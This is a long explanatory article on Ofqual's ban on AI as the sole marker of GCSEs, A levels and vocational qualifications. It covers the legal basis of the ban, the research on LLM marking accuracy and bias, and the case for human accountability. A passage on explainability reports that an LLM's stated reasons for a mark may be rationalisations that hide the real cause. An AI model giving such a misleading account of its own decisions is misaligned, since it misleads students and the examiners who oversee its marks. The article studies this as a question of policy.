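# Ofqual's rule that AI cannot be the sole marker of regulated qualifications

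## Exam marking in England and Ofqual's statements on AI

Ofqual, the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation, does not allow organisations that award regulated qualifications in England to use an AI system as the only marker of a student's work. It holds that such marking breaks the conditions every awarding organisation has to meet. The rule applies to GCSEs, which most students sit at 16, A levels, which are usually sat at 18, and the many vocational qualifications that Ofqual also regulates.

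### Who does what

Awarding organisations, not Ofqual, write the assessments and arrange the marking. These companies and charities also design the qualifications and issue the certificates. Ofqual (2024) reported in *Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence in the qualifications sector* that there were about 240 of them, issuing approximately 11 million certificates a year. Only four, the exam boards, currently offer GCSEs.

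Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, gave MPs newer figures on 13 January 2026. He put the total for 2025 at just under 12 million qualifications, about 7.5 million of them in the summer, according to the transcript, the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026). About 1.3 million students took GCSEs and A levels. Schools, colleges and training providers, which the rules call centres, teach the courses and run the exam halls. About 6,000 centres take part each summer. They also do some of the marking, mainly of coursework.

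Exam boards compete for schools' business, and Bauckham told the committee that boards sometimes break the rules because they are watching what their competitors do. Ofqual regulates them through the General Conditions of Recognition, which have the force of statute. An awarding organisation that breaks these conditions, for example through a practice that Ofqual has said "does not comply", risks a public rebuke, a fine or a legally binding special condition. In extreme cases Ofqual can withdraw its recognition, and state-funded schools and colleges then lose the funding for its qualifications. Ofqual took 26 enforcement actions in 2025.

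### How examiners mark a script

Students still write most GCSE and A level papers by hand. The exam board scans the scripts, and most examiners mark the images on a screen. *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025), Ofqual's guide for teachers, describes how the board usually splits each script into separate questions and an examiner marks many students' answers to the same question. Several people may therefore each mark part of one student's paper.

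Students will probably continue to handwrite most exams for some time. In January 2026 Ofqual was consulting on whether to let exam boards offer a few on-screen exams, but the proposals excluded every subject with more than 100,000 entries, and Bauckham did not expect the first on-screen exams before about 2030. Any AI system used to mark the largest GCSE subjects would have to read students' handwriting before it could mark their answers.

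Most examiners are current or former teachers. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), they have on average taught for 20 years and examined for 10, and they do not know the student's name or school. Before marking begins, they train on the mark scheme, which sets out what earns credit, and each must mark a sample of real answers to the required standard. This process, usually called standardisation, is meant to ensure that an answer earns the same mark whoever reads it.

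How much judgement marking takes depends on the kind of mark scheme. Some questions have a single right answer, such as a geography question asking which of four rivers is the longest, and the examiner needs no judgement to mark them. Other questions come with a list of points that earn marks. A biology paper might offer two marks for explaining why the heart beats faster during exercise: one for the idea that the muscles need more oxygen, and one for the idea that the blood must deliver it more quickly. The examiner has to decide whether a student's own wording, which may be clumsy, amounts to either point.

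Examiners usually mark essays with a levels-based scheme, which describes the work expected at each level of quality. For an essay on the causes of the First World War, the bottom level might describe simple statements with little support, and the top level a sustained argument that weighs one cause against another. The examiner picks the level that fits the essay best and then chooses a mark within it. Two competent examiners can give the same essay marks that differ by one or more without either having made a mistake.

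Computers have marked multiple-choice papers for decades, and Ofqual does not object to this. Its 2024 policy paper classes computer-based marking as a "non-AI technical system" when human experts have set the marking rules and the system cannot adapt beyond them. The dispute over AI concerns answers that require interpretation.

Exam boards keep checking examiners after marking begins. For on-screen marking, most boards use a method called seeding. Senior examiners choose some answers in advance and agree the mark for each, and the board mixes these "seeds" at random into the examiner's ordinary work. An examiner whose mark is far from the agreed one may have to stop and retrain, and the board may review the marking they have already done. Examiners who mark on paper send samples to a more senior colleague instead.

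Even with these checks, examiners mark most scripts only once. Seeding tests examiners on a small number of answers and leaves the rest unchecked, so an examiner who passes every seed can still misjudge a particular student's work. After results day, the school can ask the board for a review, in which another examiner checks the marking and corrects any error. If the school is still dissatisfied, it can appeal.

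Teachers often mark their own students' coursework, and all the teachers in a school have to mark to the same standard. The exam board then checks a sample of the work, a process called moderation, and adjusts the school's marks if they are too strict or too generous.

Jo Saxton, Bauckham's predecessor, spoke of 70,000 markers and 15 million scripts in a single year, or a little over 200 scripts per marker. The exam boards pay for this work, so a machine that could do even part of it would appeal to them.

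### From the 2020 competition to the 2023 letter

In 2020, well before chatbots became popular, Ofqual launched a competition that the education magazine Tes later described as challenging "AI experts" to come up with a system that could mark exams. The 2024 policy paper gives no result from the competition, but lists research into the abilities and performance of AI marking platforms among the work Ofqual planned to continue.

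The same year, the pandemic led the government to cancel exams, and Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed. Many students' grades fell, and after a public outcry the government abandoned the model's results within days. The episode did not involve AI marking, because there were no scripts to mark. But Bauckham told MPs in 2026 that the arrangements had separated grades too far from the performance of individual students and had not held public confidence. Maintaining public confidence is now one of the aims that shape Ofqual's approach to AI.

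In the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT and its rivals were in wide use, Saxton spoke about AI marking at the Festival of Education, an annual conference. She told the audience that relying solely on AI to mark students' work was "not something that we're going to allow", Booth reported in *Ofqual: We won't let robot markers take over*. Saxton did see a place for AI in checking human marking and spotting errors. She had also asked a chatbot what AI might do in assessment, and it listed more risks than uses.

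Her remarks combined two positions. The first was a refusal in principle, however good the technology became: AI "cannot and will not replace humans". The second was a judgement about the technology at the time, which could change as the systems improved. She called AI "miles off" being safe enough to mark alone and, in the Tes account, nowhere near as accurate as human marking. In later statements, Ofqual has mostly taken the second position, that AI is not yet ready.

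Ofqual made its formal statement in September 2023, when it wrote to all awarding organisations to confirm that using AI as a sole marker does not comply with its regulations. It was interpreting conditions that already existed. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, points out that the definition of an assessor in those conditions refers to a person. The notice also says the rule applies to centres that mark assessments themselves, so a college cannot use AI as a sole marker either.

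Three months later, Ofqual gave a slightly softer ruling on invigilation, the supervision of students during an exam. It told awarding organisations that using AI as the sole remote invigilator was "unlikely to be compliant".

### The 2024 policy paper

Ofqual published its position on 24 April 2024 at the request of the cabinet ministers for education and for science and technology. The policy paper covers marking, students' misuse of AI and remote invigilation, and it rests on what Ofqual calls a precautionary principle. Ofqual would guard against inappropriate uses of AI in the most critical processes and stay open to new uses that complied with its rules. In practice, anyone who wants to introduce an AI marker has to provide evidence that it is fit for the job, without Ofqual first having to show that it would do harm.

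Ofqual argued for caution because grades affect which courses and jobs are open to a student, and because employers and universities rely on them. With millions of certificates awarded each year, Ofqual thought it important to put stability first and to keep "untested technologies" out of the highest-stakes assessment.

The principle has five objectives: ensuring fairness for students, maintaining the validity of qualifications, protecting security, maintaining public confidence and enabling innovation. Validity here means, roughly, that a mark can be used as evidence of the knowledge and skills the assessment is meant to test. The first four objectives are mostly reasons to restrict AI, while the last is a reason to allow it. Ofqual promised not to prevent innovation that was in students' best interests. In late 2023 it had already set up a service where awarding organisations could ask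 how the rules would apply to new ideas, including those that used AI.

The paper covers marking only briefly, and Ofqual gives two grounds for its view that AI cannot be the sole marker. Using AI this way does not meet the requirement for human judgement in marking decisions, and the potential for bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make the results unfair. A good enough trial might settle doubts about accuracy, but Ofqual would still have to change or reinterpret its rules on human judgement, because a machine's output is not a person's judgement. Ofqual leaves the possibility open. It writes that "further information and evidence will be needed" before it could be assured that AI is appropriate as a sole marker, and it reserves the right to add, remove or amend rules.

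### The restatements of January 2026

Bauckham became interim chief regulator around the start of 2024 and has taken the same view. He told MPs on 13 January 2026 that Ofqual did not believe AI was "yet ready to undertake sole marking of student work", citing its errors and the difficulty of explaining or challenging its marks. But he said Ofqual encouraged exam boards to use AI to check the quality of question papers and to detect unexpected patterns in an examiner's marking.

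The committee's chair also asked about students who use AI to assess their practice essays. Bauckham had no objection, provided they also checked with an experienced teacher. He praised a further education college in Reading where a teacher had built an AI tool to help mark the work of a large GCSE English class. Ofqual objects to AI deciding marks that count towards a qualification, which these marks do not.

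The next day Ofqual published a working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking*, to encourage debate about where AI might fit into marking. The paper drew on discussions with technology experts, awarding organisations and academics, and did not change the rule. In an accompanying blog post, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but said that "for the moment" it was "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking".

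### The revision of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Ofqual replaced the 2024 policy paper with a new version. The request came from three ministers instead of two, with the addition of the Secretary of State for Business and Trade. The emphasis of the official summary also changed. In 2024 Ofqual introduced the subject by describing the new opportunities that generative AI created in assessment and the risks it posed in coursework. The 2026 summary adds that AI, used responsibly, can improve efficiency and productivity and promote growth across the sector. Ofqual now undertakes to enable safe innovation, keep its regulation proportionate, transparent and effective, and continue managing the risks.

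The five objectives are unchanged. Ofqual's notice of the revision, reposted by BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, as *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, states that the regulatory approach "remains the same". The new version has two parts, one on how awarding organisations may use AI and the other on how students' use of it affects assessment. RM's commentary *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* places marking in the first part, along with the design and delivery of assessments. RM is adding AI marking to its own assessment platform.

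Ofqual has since turned to students' use of AI. In the *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), dated 18 November, Bauckham wrote that it was becoming harder to establish whether unsupervised work, especially extended writing, was entirely the student's own. He said Ofqual would soon propose changes to coursework in A level history and the three A level English qualifications. The letter does not mention AI marking, but the changes could affect the marking load. Coursework makes up about a fifth of those A levels, and if the writing moves into exams, exam boards will need examiners for more of the essays that take the most judgement to mark.

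## What "sole marker" and "human judgement" mean in the rules

Ofqual's rulebook does not define "sole marker" or "human judgement", and its list of definitions does not mention artificial intelligence. The ban is an inference from older conditions about examiners. It is short and mostly sound, but it leaves unclear whether some of the most likely uses of AI are allowed.

### From Condition H1.1 to the ban

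The argument starts from Condition H1.1, on marking. Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors* quotes it in a summary of good practice in training examiners. Each awarding organisation must have "effective arrangements" to ensure, as far as possible, that assessors understand the criteria for telling better work from worse, and that these criteria are "accurately applied". The full wording, which the awarding organisation TLM reproduces in its *Regulatory Conditions*, also requires assessors to apply the criteria consistently, regardless of the assessor, student or centre. TLM recorded a review of its own procedures against the condition in March 2012, more than ten years before ChatGPT was released.

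In the current rulebook, Ofqual's *Section J* defines an assessor as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", and adds that this involves using a set of criteria "to make judgements" about the level a student has reached. If a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is the only marker of an essay, then no person has judged it. This means no assessor has applied the criteria to the essay, so the awarding organisation has not met H1.1.

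Ofqual's reading of H1.1 is more natural than the alternative, because a duty on assessors to apply the criteria consistently makes little sense if they need not apply them at all. But the wording leaves room for dispute. H1.1 is about arrangements, qualified by "as far as possible", and does not state outright that assessors must do all the marking. For the technical qualifications within T levels, which are vocational courses for students over 16, Ofqual's *Marking and moderation (Conditions TQ9 to TQ10)* does require that "all marking will be carried out by Assessors", except where a centre does the marking. One could argue that Ofqual would have used the same words in H1.1 if it had meant the same thing.

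The rules say that "person" includes companies and other bodies unless the context suggests otherwise. The context is against treating an exam board as the assessor and the LLM as its tool. H1.1 requires assessors to understand the criteria, and the T level rules require each of them to receive training and to have no personal interest in the outcome. The definition of reliability also mentions inconsistent marking by "human Assessors", although the word "human" could imply that there are other kinds of assessor.

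Anyone who wanted to use these gaps would also have to take account of the Principles Condition, which Ofqual introduced in the year to March 2026. It sets out the expectations behind the detailed rules, and Ofqual designed it partly for "novel or ambiguous circumstances", which surely include AI marking.

"Judgement" is the harder word to define. In its January 2026 working paper, Ofqual suggests keeping it for deliberation and using "reckoning" for processes more like calculation. On this usage, an LLM that turns an essay into a number would be reckoning, however good its numbers were. But human markers reckon too. The paper lists matching and scanning among their strategies, alongside scrutinising and evaluating, and an examiner who compares a ticked box with an answer key is hardly deliberating. The most workable reading of the requirement for human judgement is that a person must interpret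 any answer that needs interpreting. The requirement cannot sensibly mean that someone must deliberate over every mark.

### What a breach can cost

Ofqual's *Regulatory efficiency report 2026* records 23 special conditions and six fines in the year to March 2026, up from 14 special conditions and five fines the year before. A special condition is an extra rule for one awarding organisation. Ofqual also accepted two undertakings, in which an awarding organisation commits itself to particular steps. It issued no directions, which are orders to take or stop particular steps.

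A public rebuke has no direct financial cost, but it may matter to exam boards that compete for schools. In July 2026 the chief regulator rebuked Pearson for preventable failures, unrelated to AI, in an A level maths paper that tens of thousands of students had sat the previous summer, as Booth (2026) reported in *Pearson rebuked over A-level maths paper failures*.

Withdrawal of recognition is the most serious sanction. Condition A1, in the archived text of Ofqual's *Section A*, bars an awarding organisation from making itself unsuitable for recognition through conduct that has, or is likely to have, an "Adverse Effect". That term includes harm to public confidence in qualifications, so a board that secretly let an LLM mark alone could cause an adverse effect even if every mark was right. This would not necessarily make the board unsuitable for recognition, and for a first offence a fine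 or a special condition seems much more likely than withdrawal.

### Where fixed rules end and AI begins

If the definition of an assessor excludes AI because AI is not a person, it also seems to exclude optical scanning software, which nobody objects to. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest exam boards, explains that boards use this software to mark multiple-choice scripts.

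Ofqual's 2024 policy paper does not count computer marking as AI, but only if the system keeps to "marking matrices", which are tables set by human experts that match answers to marks. Ofqual takes two features of AI from a government white paper. An "adaptive" tool can extend beyond the purpose its makers first designed it for, and an "autonomous" one can make decisions without a human in the process.

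This settles the case of the multiple-choice paper. It also suggests that the scanner is consistent with H1.1 because people made all the judgements when they wrote the answer key, which fixed the mark for every possible response before the exam and left the machine nothing to interpret. Experts also write the mark scheme for an LLM, but a mark scheme that reserves the top level for "a sustained argument" does not settle which essays contain one, so much of the decision remains to be made when each essay is marked.

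Like a scanner, a program that gives a mark for "oxygen" and for a list of misspellings does not count as AI, provided that experts drew up the list and the program cannot add to it. It may still mark badly. If the experts forgot "O2", a student who wrote it gets nothing. Ofqual's *Section D* requires every qualification to be valid and reliable as far as possible, so the awarding organisation is responsible for a poor list even though no AI was involved. Lists also work best where marking is already easy. According to the working paper, the short answers that are hardest for computers to mark are those that students can get right in many ways, not all of them predictable.

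Ofqual's line is less helpful for the systems in between. Developers of older essay-marking programs chose which features of the writing to measure, then used human-marked essays to work out how much each feature should count. Experts can see exactly how such a program reaches a mark, and it always gives the same essay the same mark. A deep neural network trained on marked answers is just as consistent, but nobody can readily explain its marks. Experts did not set the marking matrices in either case, so the exemption does not fit. But a program that only marks one kind of essay has not obviously gone beyond its original purpose, so "adaptive" does not fit well either. The working paper avoids the problem by calling the whole range "AI and automated marking systems". An awarding organisation would be prudent to assume that only systems using rules written by people are exempt, since the definition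 of an assessor excludes every machine and the 2024 paper makes an exception for just one kind.

### Sole marker and primary marker

In its September 2023 letter, Ofqual ruled out AI as a "sole marker", and it repeated the phrase in its 2024 policy paper. The working paper mostly keeps to this, and its summary refers to AI as "the sole mechanism for determining a student's mark". But when describing the background, Ofqual writes that using AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply with current regulations, and cites the 2024 paper, which does not mention primary markers.

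A primary marker gives the first and normally final mark, which others may check. If the ban covers only sole markers, an exam board could perhaps let an LLM mark first and have people check the results. A ban that also covers primary markers would rule this out, however thorough the checks.

The definition of an assessor supports the narrower ban, at least where a person checks every mark, because it covers people who undertake "the review of marking" as well as those who mark. An examiner who reads every essay, compares it with the mark scheme and then confirms or changes the LLM's mark appears to meet the definition, even though the LLM marked first. This arrangement looks lawful under the wording of the conditions, but it may not be under the wording of the working paper, depending on whether the LLM still counts as the primary marker when a person reconsiders every mark.

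The conditions carry more weight than the working paper, which is meant to encourage debate and cannot add to the law. Still, the paper is the regulator's account of what its rules require, and few awarding organisations would want to test that account by using AI to mark a live exam. The notice that accompanied the July 2026 revision, as copied by BATOD, says the regulatory approach is unchanged, which does not help to choose between the two phrases. The working paper describes what kind of human involvement would be sufficient, and how much, as a "key regulatory question" that is still open.

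### When the LLM marks first

If an LLM marks every essay and an examiner approves each mark without reading the work, the LLM is effectively the sole marker, even though a person's name is attached to every result. The examiner has not used any criteria to judge the work, so they do not meet the definition of an assessor. Ofqual's working paper likewise treats the AI as the decision-maker if a person approves its decision without checking it.

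A board is more likely to give the examiner the essay on screen, a suggested mark beside it and a target for the day. The working paper cites evidence that people are worse at checking work that is mostly correct than at doing the original task. If an LLM gives an acceptable mark to 49 essays in every 50, the examiner has to stay alert through 49 approvals to catch one mistake. Reading the LLM's explanation instead of the essay is not enough, because the reasoning steps that AI systems report do not necessarily reflect how they reached their answer. The rules do not state how closely a reviewer has to read, and a board's records would not show whether an approval took ten seconds or ten minutes unless the board tracked the time.

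Re-marking only a sample is harder to classify. Suppose an LLM marks 100,000 essays and examiners re-mark 5,000 of them. The LLM is the sole marker for the other 95,000 students, but someone could argue that it isn't the sole marker overall because people are part of the process. The working paper's phrase "a student's mark" suggests looking at each student separately, and so does the definition of an assessor, which concerns the level that "a Learner" has demonstrated. On this reading the design breaks the rule, and more clearly so if the ban also covers primary markers. The working paper does list human second marking of "all or a subset" of answers as a possible model, but only when discussing what might happen if AI were ever the primary marker.

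The exam boards might find this unfair, since they already check human examiners by sampling and leave most scripts with a single mark. The comparison fails in law because a person has judged all of those scripts, including the ones nobody checks.

A board could have people mark only the answers the LLM is least confident about, instead of a random sample. The e-Assessment Association, a professional body for people who work with assessment technology, describes one such system in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. The project automatically referred lower-confidence answers to people and reached more than 91% agreement with moderated benchmark marks across tens of thousands of answers. The association presents this as a way to use examiners' expertise where it adds most.

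Referral by confidence faces the same legal objection as sampling, because no person judges the answers that the LLM marks with confidence. There is also a practical objection. An LLM's built-in measure of confidence reflects how likely the next piece of text is, not how likely the mark is to be right. Developers can instead prompt the model to rate its own certainty or compare several of its answers, but Ofqual notes that these methods are not always reliable either. Referral by confidence leaves the LLM's confident mistakes unread, so a board that relied on it would also need a random sample to find some of them and show roughly how common they were.

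### When a person marks first

The texts clearly allow an LLM to pick out marks that look unusual when an examiner marks every answer. In 2024 Ofqual saw opportunities for AI to "complement and quality assure human marking", and it has since encouraged this use. A person still decides the mark if another examiner reviews the answer after the LLM flags it. But if the software substitutes its own mark, the LLM has determined that student's result, even though an examiner marked the answer first.

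A college tutor who marks students' coursework is an assessor, just as an exam board's examiner is, because the definition depends on what someone does and not on who employs them. Gateway Qualifications applies the ban to centres' internal quality assurance too, so a college could not leave all the checking of a tutor's marks to an LLM. That is stricter than anything in Ofqual's own papers, but it follows from the definition, which includes "the review of marking". A tutor who asks an LLM for a second opinion and then reaches an independent judgement seems to be within the rules, but pasting in the coursework and copying out the mark breaks them. The awarding organisation's later check of a sample would not fix this, since students outside the sample would still have marks that no person had judged. H1.1 places the duty on the awarding organisation, which may never learn how the tutor arrived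 at the marks.

### The comparison with invigilation

Ofqual's ruling on remote invigilation shows that its decisions do not rest only on the wording of the definitions. Section J defines invigilation as supervision "by an appropriate person", so the argument against AI-only marking would seem to apply there too. Yet Ofqual used "unlikely to be compliant" for invigilation and the firmer "does not comply" for marking. It also gave more practical reasons, writing that human involvement was "currently" the best way to secure effective invigilation and promising to review the position as evidence came in.

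Ofqual has not explained the difference. One possible reason is that an invigilator watches for problems that someone else will investigate, while a marker decides the result. Another is that a company running monitoring software can more plausibly count as "an appropriate person" than as someone who judges essays. The softer wording has changed little in practice so far. After the July 2026 revision, RM, which sells remote invigilation with AI elements, still considered AI-only invigilation incompatible with Ofqual's requirements.

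The legal argument could be criticised as circular. AI may not mark because markers are people, and markers are people because Ofqual defines them that way. Ofqual was hardly choosing between examiners and LLMs when it wrote H1.1, and it could now change the definition, a right it reserved in 2024. It also has a duty to consider the desirability of innovation, and in the year to March 2026 it asked awarding organisations whether regulation was a barrier to innovative uses of AI.

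The objection is right about the definition, which shows that AI-only marking is against the rules today but gives no reason to keep those rules. To justify keeping them, Ofqual has to rely on its other arguments, about whether a machine's marks would be valid and fair and whether anyone could explain them to a student who got the wrong grade.

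## Ofqual's reasons: validity, fairness, explainability and accountability

Ofqual's 2024 policy paper only briefly stated the reasons for the rule: the lack of human judgement, and the risk of unfairness from bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency. The January 2026 working paper develops the concern about inaccuracy into an argument about validity, sets out why AI marks are so hard to explain, and adds an argument about accountability. In *Ofqual boss*, an article published in Tes the same day as the working paper, Bauckham (2026) mainly emphasised public trust.

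Some of these reasons depend on how good the models are, and the models have improved since Ofqual gathered its evidence. Others would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

### Why matching the examiners is not enough

Ofqual accepts agreement between an AI marker's marks and examiners' marks as evidence of validity, but not as proof. Two markers can give the same mark for different features of an answer, so an AI marker could agree with examiners without rewarding what the question is meant to test.

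For example, good essays tend to be longer than bad ones, so a program that mostly counted words would agree with examiners fairly often. But it would undermark a student who argued concisely, and once other students found out, they would start padding their essays. Ofqual notes that developers of older essay-marking programs have to decide whether to include length, because including it can bring a program's marks closer to the examiners'.

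Nobody chooses which features of an answer an LLM uses to mark it, so the exam board has to find out by experiment which ones matter. Ofqual connects this to Condition H5.2, which concerns taking account of all of a student's admissible evidence. Without further tests, a board could not tell whether an AI system had ignored the second half of an essay.

Boards also check human examiners by agreement. An examiner whose marks match those on the seed scripts carries on marking, and nobody investigates what they were looking for. But boards have other grounds for trusting examiners, who have usually taught the subject for years and can discuss a difficult answer with a colleague. In guidance that Ofqual cites, the American testing organisation ETS says that two examiners disagree because of their individual quirks, while an examiner and a machine may also disagree because of a systematic difference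 that affects every script of a certain type.

If a model kept matching senior examiners on answers chosen because they were unusual, such as brilliant short essays and fluent nonsense, it would be hard to argue that the model was rewarding the wrong things. Ofqual cites tests in which marking engines built on BERT, an early language model from Google, gave too much credit to shuffled words and to nonsense in complex language. BERT is much older than the models a board would use now, so these results are mainly useful for deciding what to test.

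### How closely current models match examiners

The working paper quotes five judgements of AI marking, all from 2024 and mostly about GPT-4 or related models. Casabianca and colleagues, for example, found the evidence "too weak" to support reporting GPT-4's scores unless people or an older scoring engine had also scored the work. AI marking results from 2026 are much better.

The most relevant study is *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026), which tested off-the-shelf LLMs on 32,534 real answers to 328 questions from GCSE mock exams in five subjects, including handwritten work. Two examiners had marked each answer. The study measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-mark gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-mark gap. The best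 models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. They coped with English essays and messy handwritten maths.

This is a high bar because both examiners' quirks reduce their agreement with each other, and a model can beat that level of agreement only by staying closer to their shared view than a single examiner usually does. There are two reasons for caution. All three authors work for Medly AI, a firm with a commercial interest in AI marking. Teachers also often build mocks from past papers, whose questions and mark schemes may already be online and in a model's training data. The model would not have that advantage with a new exam paper.

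*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports similar results for national exams in Estonia. LLMs scored the essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, and often agreed with the raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other. Their scores always fell within the range of the human scores. The paper still recommends leaving people responsible for final decisions.

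*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) found a concordance of 0.81 between GPT-5's marks and a human marker's, where 1 would mean identical marks. The LLM matched the human marker less closely when it used the researchers' pipeline, which divided marking into a sequence of steps. This supports Ofqual's point about validity, because the method that looked more like proper marking produced the worse match. A close match with a human's marks is therefore little guide to how the LLM arrived at its own.

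Good results in one setting also do not guarantee good results in another. According to *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. Errors can also be mostly in one direction. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk used GPT-4 to grade 252 thermodynamics exams. When the system passed a student, it was right about 95% of the time, but it passed only about half of the students who should have passed.

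### Questions that nobody has tried before

Because performance varies so much, Ofqual wants evidence about the particular qualification, including its students, the skills it tests and its question types. This evidence is hard to collect for GCSEs and A levels because boards write new papers for each exam series and almost never try out the questions first. Automated essay scoring is well established in TOEFL, an English language test that repeats the same kind of task, so a company can study its system's performance on that task once and use the findings for years.

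Schneider and colleagues, whose work on short answers Ofqual cites, recommend checking an automated marker on every new exam, though they call the extra human marking a "major hurdle". This may be easier for an exam board, since senior examiners already agree marks for a sample of real answers every summer. The board could test an LLM on those answers before letting it mark others.

Such a sample would quickly show whether the model had misread the mark scheme. It would be much less useful for detecting problems that affect a small group. If the board had 500 agreed answers, only about ten would come from a group that made up 2% of students.

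### Whether an LLM has to understand the answer

In the blog post accompanying Ofqual's working paper *Using AI in marking* (2026), two of the regulator's staff write that LLMs "lack true semantic understanding and the capacity for human-like judgement". If marking an essay means judging what the student meant, and LLMs do not understand meaning, then LLMs cannot really mark essays.

Whether LLMs understand language is disputed, and the working paper acknowledges a long philosophical debate about whether modelling understanding accurately is the same as having it. Much of Ofqual's evidence consists of particular failures that later models may not repeat. One model could plan routes through New York without having formed a correct map of the streets, but it did much worse when researchers introduced detours. Other models changed their answers when a word was replaced by a synonym.

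The claim also supports Ofqual's case less than its prominence suggests. The working paper itself concludes that the established methods for judging validity do not require a marking system to have human-like understanding. Testing companies have for years used older scoring engines that had none. Human examiners still have a practical advantage. When an answer makes no sense at first, they can stop and work out what the student was trying to say. A board could test whether an LLM does this as well by giving it odd but correct answers.

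### Fairness and where the errors fall

An AI system that worked less well for some groups than for others would fail the consistency requirement in Condition H1.1, however accurate it was on average.

The likely source of bias depends on the system. A program trained on examiners' marks will learn any prejudice those marks contain. A general-purpose LLM that follows a mark scheme avoids this problem, but it may have picked up biases from its training text, which developers rarely describe in full. An LLM given further training on marked scripts could have both kinds of bias.

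Bauckham's main example is a 2024 study by Johnson and Zhang, who asked GPT-4o to score essays without showing it any examples. The gap between its marks and human marks differed by the writers' race and ethnicity. GPT-4o was also better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than the essay's score, so hiding students' names would not have been enough to prevent bias. The researchers could not tell which features of the writing were responsible. Their finding is a reason to test current models, but a study of one model from 2024 does not show whether they have the same bias.

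RM (2025) reports that, during development, its marking engine unexpectedly penalised misspellings, which would have been unfair to students with dyslexia or dyspraxia. RM's team changed the model so that a misspelt answer would count as long as it was understandable.

A high average can hide such a problem. Suppose an AI system marks one script from each of 1,000 students and agrees with the examiners on 900 of them, or 90%. Of the 100 disagreements, 60 fall on one group of 100 students, perhaps those who speak English as a second language. If the disagreements had fallen at random, that group would have had about ten. The system therefore agrees with the examiners on only 40% of the group's scripts, compared with about 96% of the other students' scripts.

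Suppose that the system gave each of those 60 scripts three marks too few and that its other errors cancelled out. The group's average would fall by 1.8 marks, but the average for all 1,000 students would fall by only 0.18. A board that looked only at the overall average might miss this. It would have to compare AI and human marks separately for each group, as Johnson and Zhang did. A larger gap for one group could also mean that examiners had undervalued its work and the machine had not. Senior examiners could settle the question by re-marking some of the scripts without seeing either mark.

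The e-Assessment Association points out that human markers also make mistakes, citing fatigue, inconsistency and "marker drift". It argues that the right question is whether AI can make assessment fairer and more accurate, not whether AI is perfect. A possible answer in the working paper comes from Newton, an assessment researcher, who wrote in 2023 that the public tolerates random error more readily than bias. On this view, society adopted exams partly to stop opportunities going to people with money or connections. Biased marking defeats that purpose, so it is less tolerable than random error, which favours nobody.

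Newton's point explains why a lower error rate would not be enough to justify AI marking. But it concerns what people tolerate, and a student who misses a university place because an examiner was tired loses as much as one who misses it because of bias. Human errors are also not all random, since an examiner may react to handwriting or dialect.

The scale of AI marking is a better reason for concern. Several examiners often share a script, so one person's prejudice affects a limited number of marks. If a single LLM marked a whole subject, its bias against a group could affect every student in that group on every question. But a fault in one system is easier to find and correct than the separate faults of thousands of examiners. Newton's argument justifies testing for bias before using AI, but if an AI system proved less biased than the examiners, the same argument would support using the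 AI.

### What an explanation is for

The government's framework for regulating AI distinguishes transparency from explainability. Transparency means telling people how, when and for what purposes an AI system is used. Explainability is the extent to which they can understand how it reached its decision. An exam board could fully disclose its use of an LLM and still be unable to explain how the LLM arrived at a particular mark.

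Programs with fixed rules and older essay-marking programs pose no such problem, because experts can trace how they reach a mark. A deep neural network may have billions of internal values, and even its designers cannot follow how these combine. LLMs are networks of this kind. They may also give the same answer different marks at different times, even on settings meant to prevent this, and their owners may update them without notice. A board might therefore be unable to reproduce a mark it had to explain.

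An LLM can give fluent reasons for a mark that refer to the mark scheme. But Naismith and colleagues warned in 2023 that GPT-4's stated reasons might be rationalisations of a decision based on "biasing features". For example, an LLM might mark an essay down for its nonstandard grammar but write that it lacks supporting evidence. The student and teacher would then look for missing evidence and not find the real cause. Other software can estimate which words most influenced a mark, but Lottridge and colleagues judged in 2024 that these methods could not yet explain AI marks satisfactorily.

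Another approach is to give the LLM smaller decisions to make. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) describes a system tried on 1,752 handwritten maths scripts from an engineering entrance exam. The LLM decides whether the answer meets each criterion and writes a justification, and ordinary software then calculates the score. A student could dispute one criterion at a time. The system still does not reveal why the LLM decided as it did, and an essay is harder to divide up this way.

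Examiners cannot fully report their reasoning either. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold AI to an "unrealistically high standard", because human decisions are also opaque. Maclure replied in 2021 that one mind should not be compared with one machine. Courts have procedures to limit the effect of a judge's biases, and exam boards likewise train and monitor examiners because examiners are fallible.

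Maclure's reply explains why people can reasonably trust opaque examiners, but it does not rule out trusting opaque machines. A board could put an LLM through the same checks, plus many that no examiner would have time for. It is harder to answer Adams's 2023 point that people can often understand each other's decisions because they know the norms others follow. A history teacher can usually guess why another history teacher gave an essay 14 out of 20, but has less to go on when the marker was an LLM.

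The amount of explanation needed also depends on its purpose. A student who disputes a mark mainly needs to know whether the essay fits the description of the level above, and another examiner can check that without knowing how the LLM works. To find a hidden bias, the board has to know what influenced the marks across thousands of scripts, which a plausible explanation of one essay's mark does not show.

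### Who answers for the mark

Better models could overcome the objections about accuracy, consistency and bias, and better research might make their marks explainable, but Ofqual's argument about accountability would remain. Aloisi (2023), writing as head of research and development at the exam board AQA, took a similar view in *AI and exam marking*, arguing that AI systems could not be good markers "even when they are accurate".

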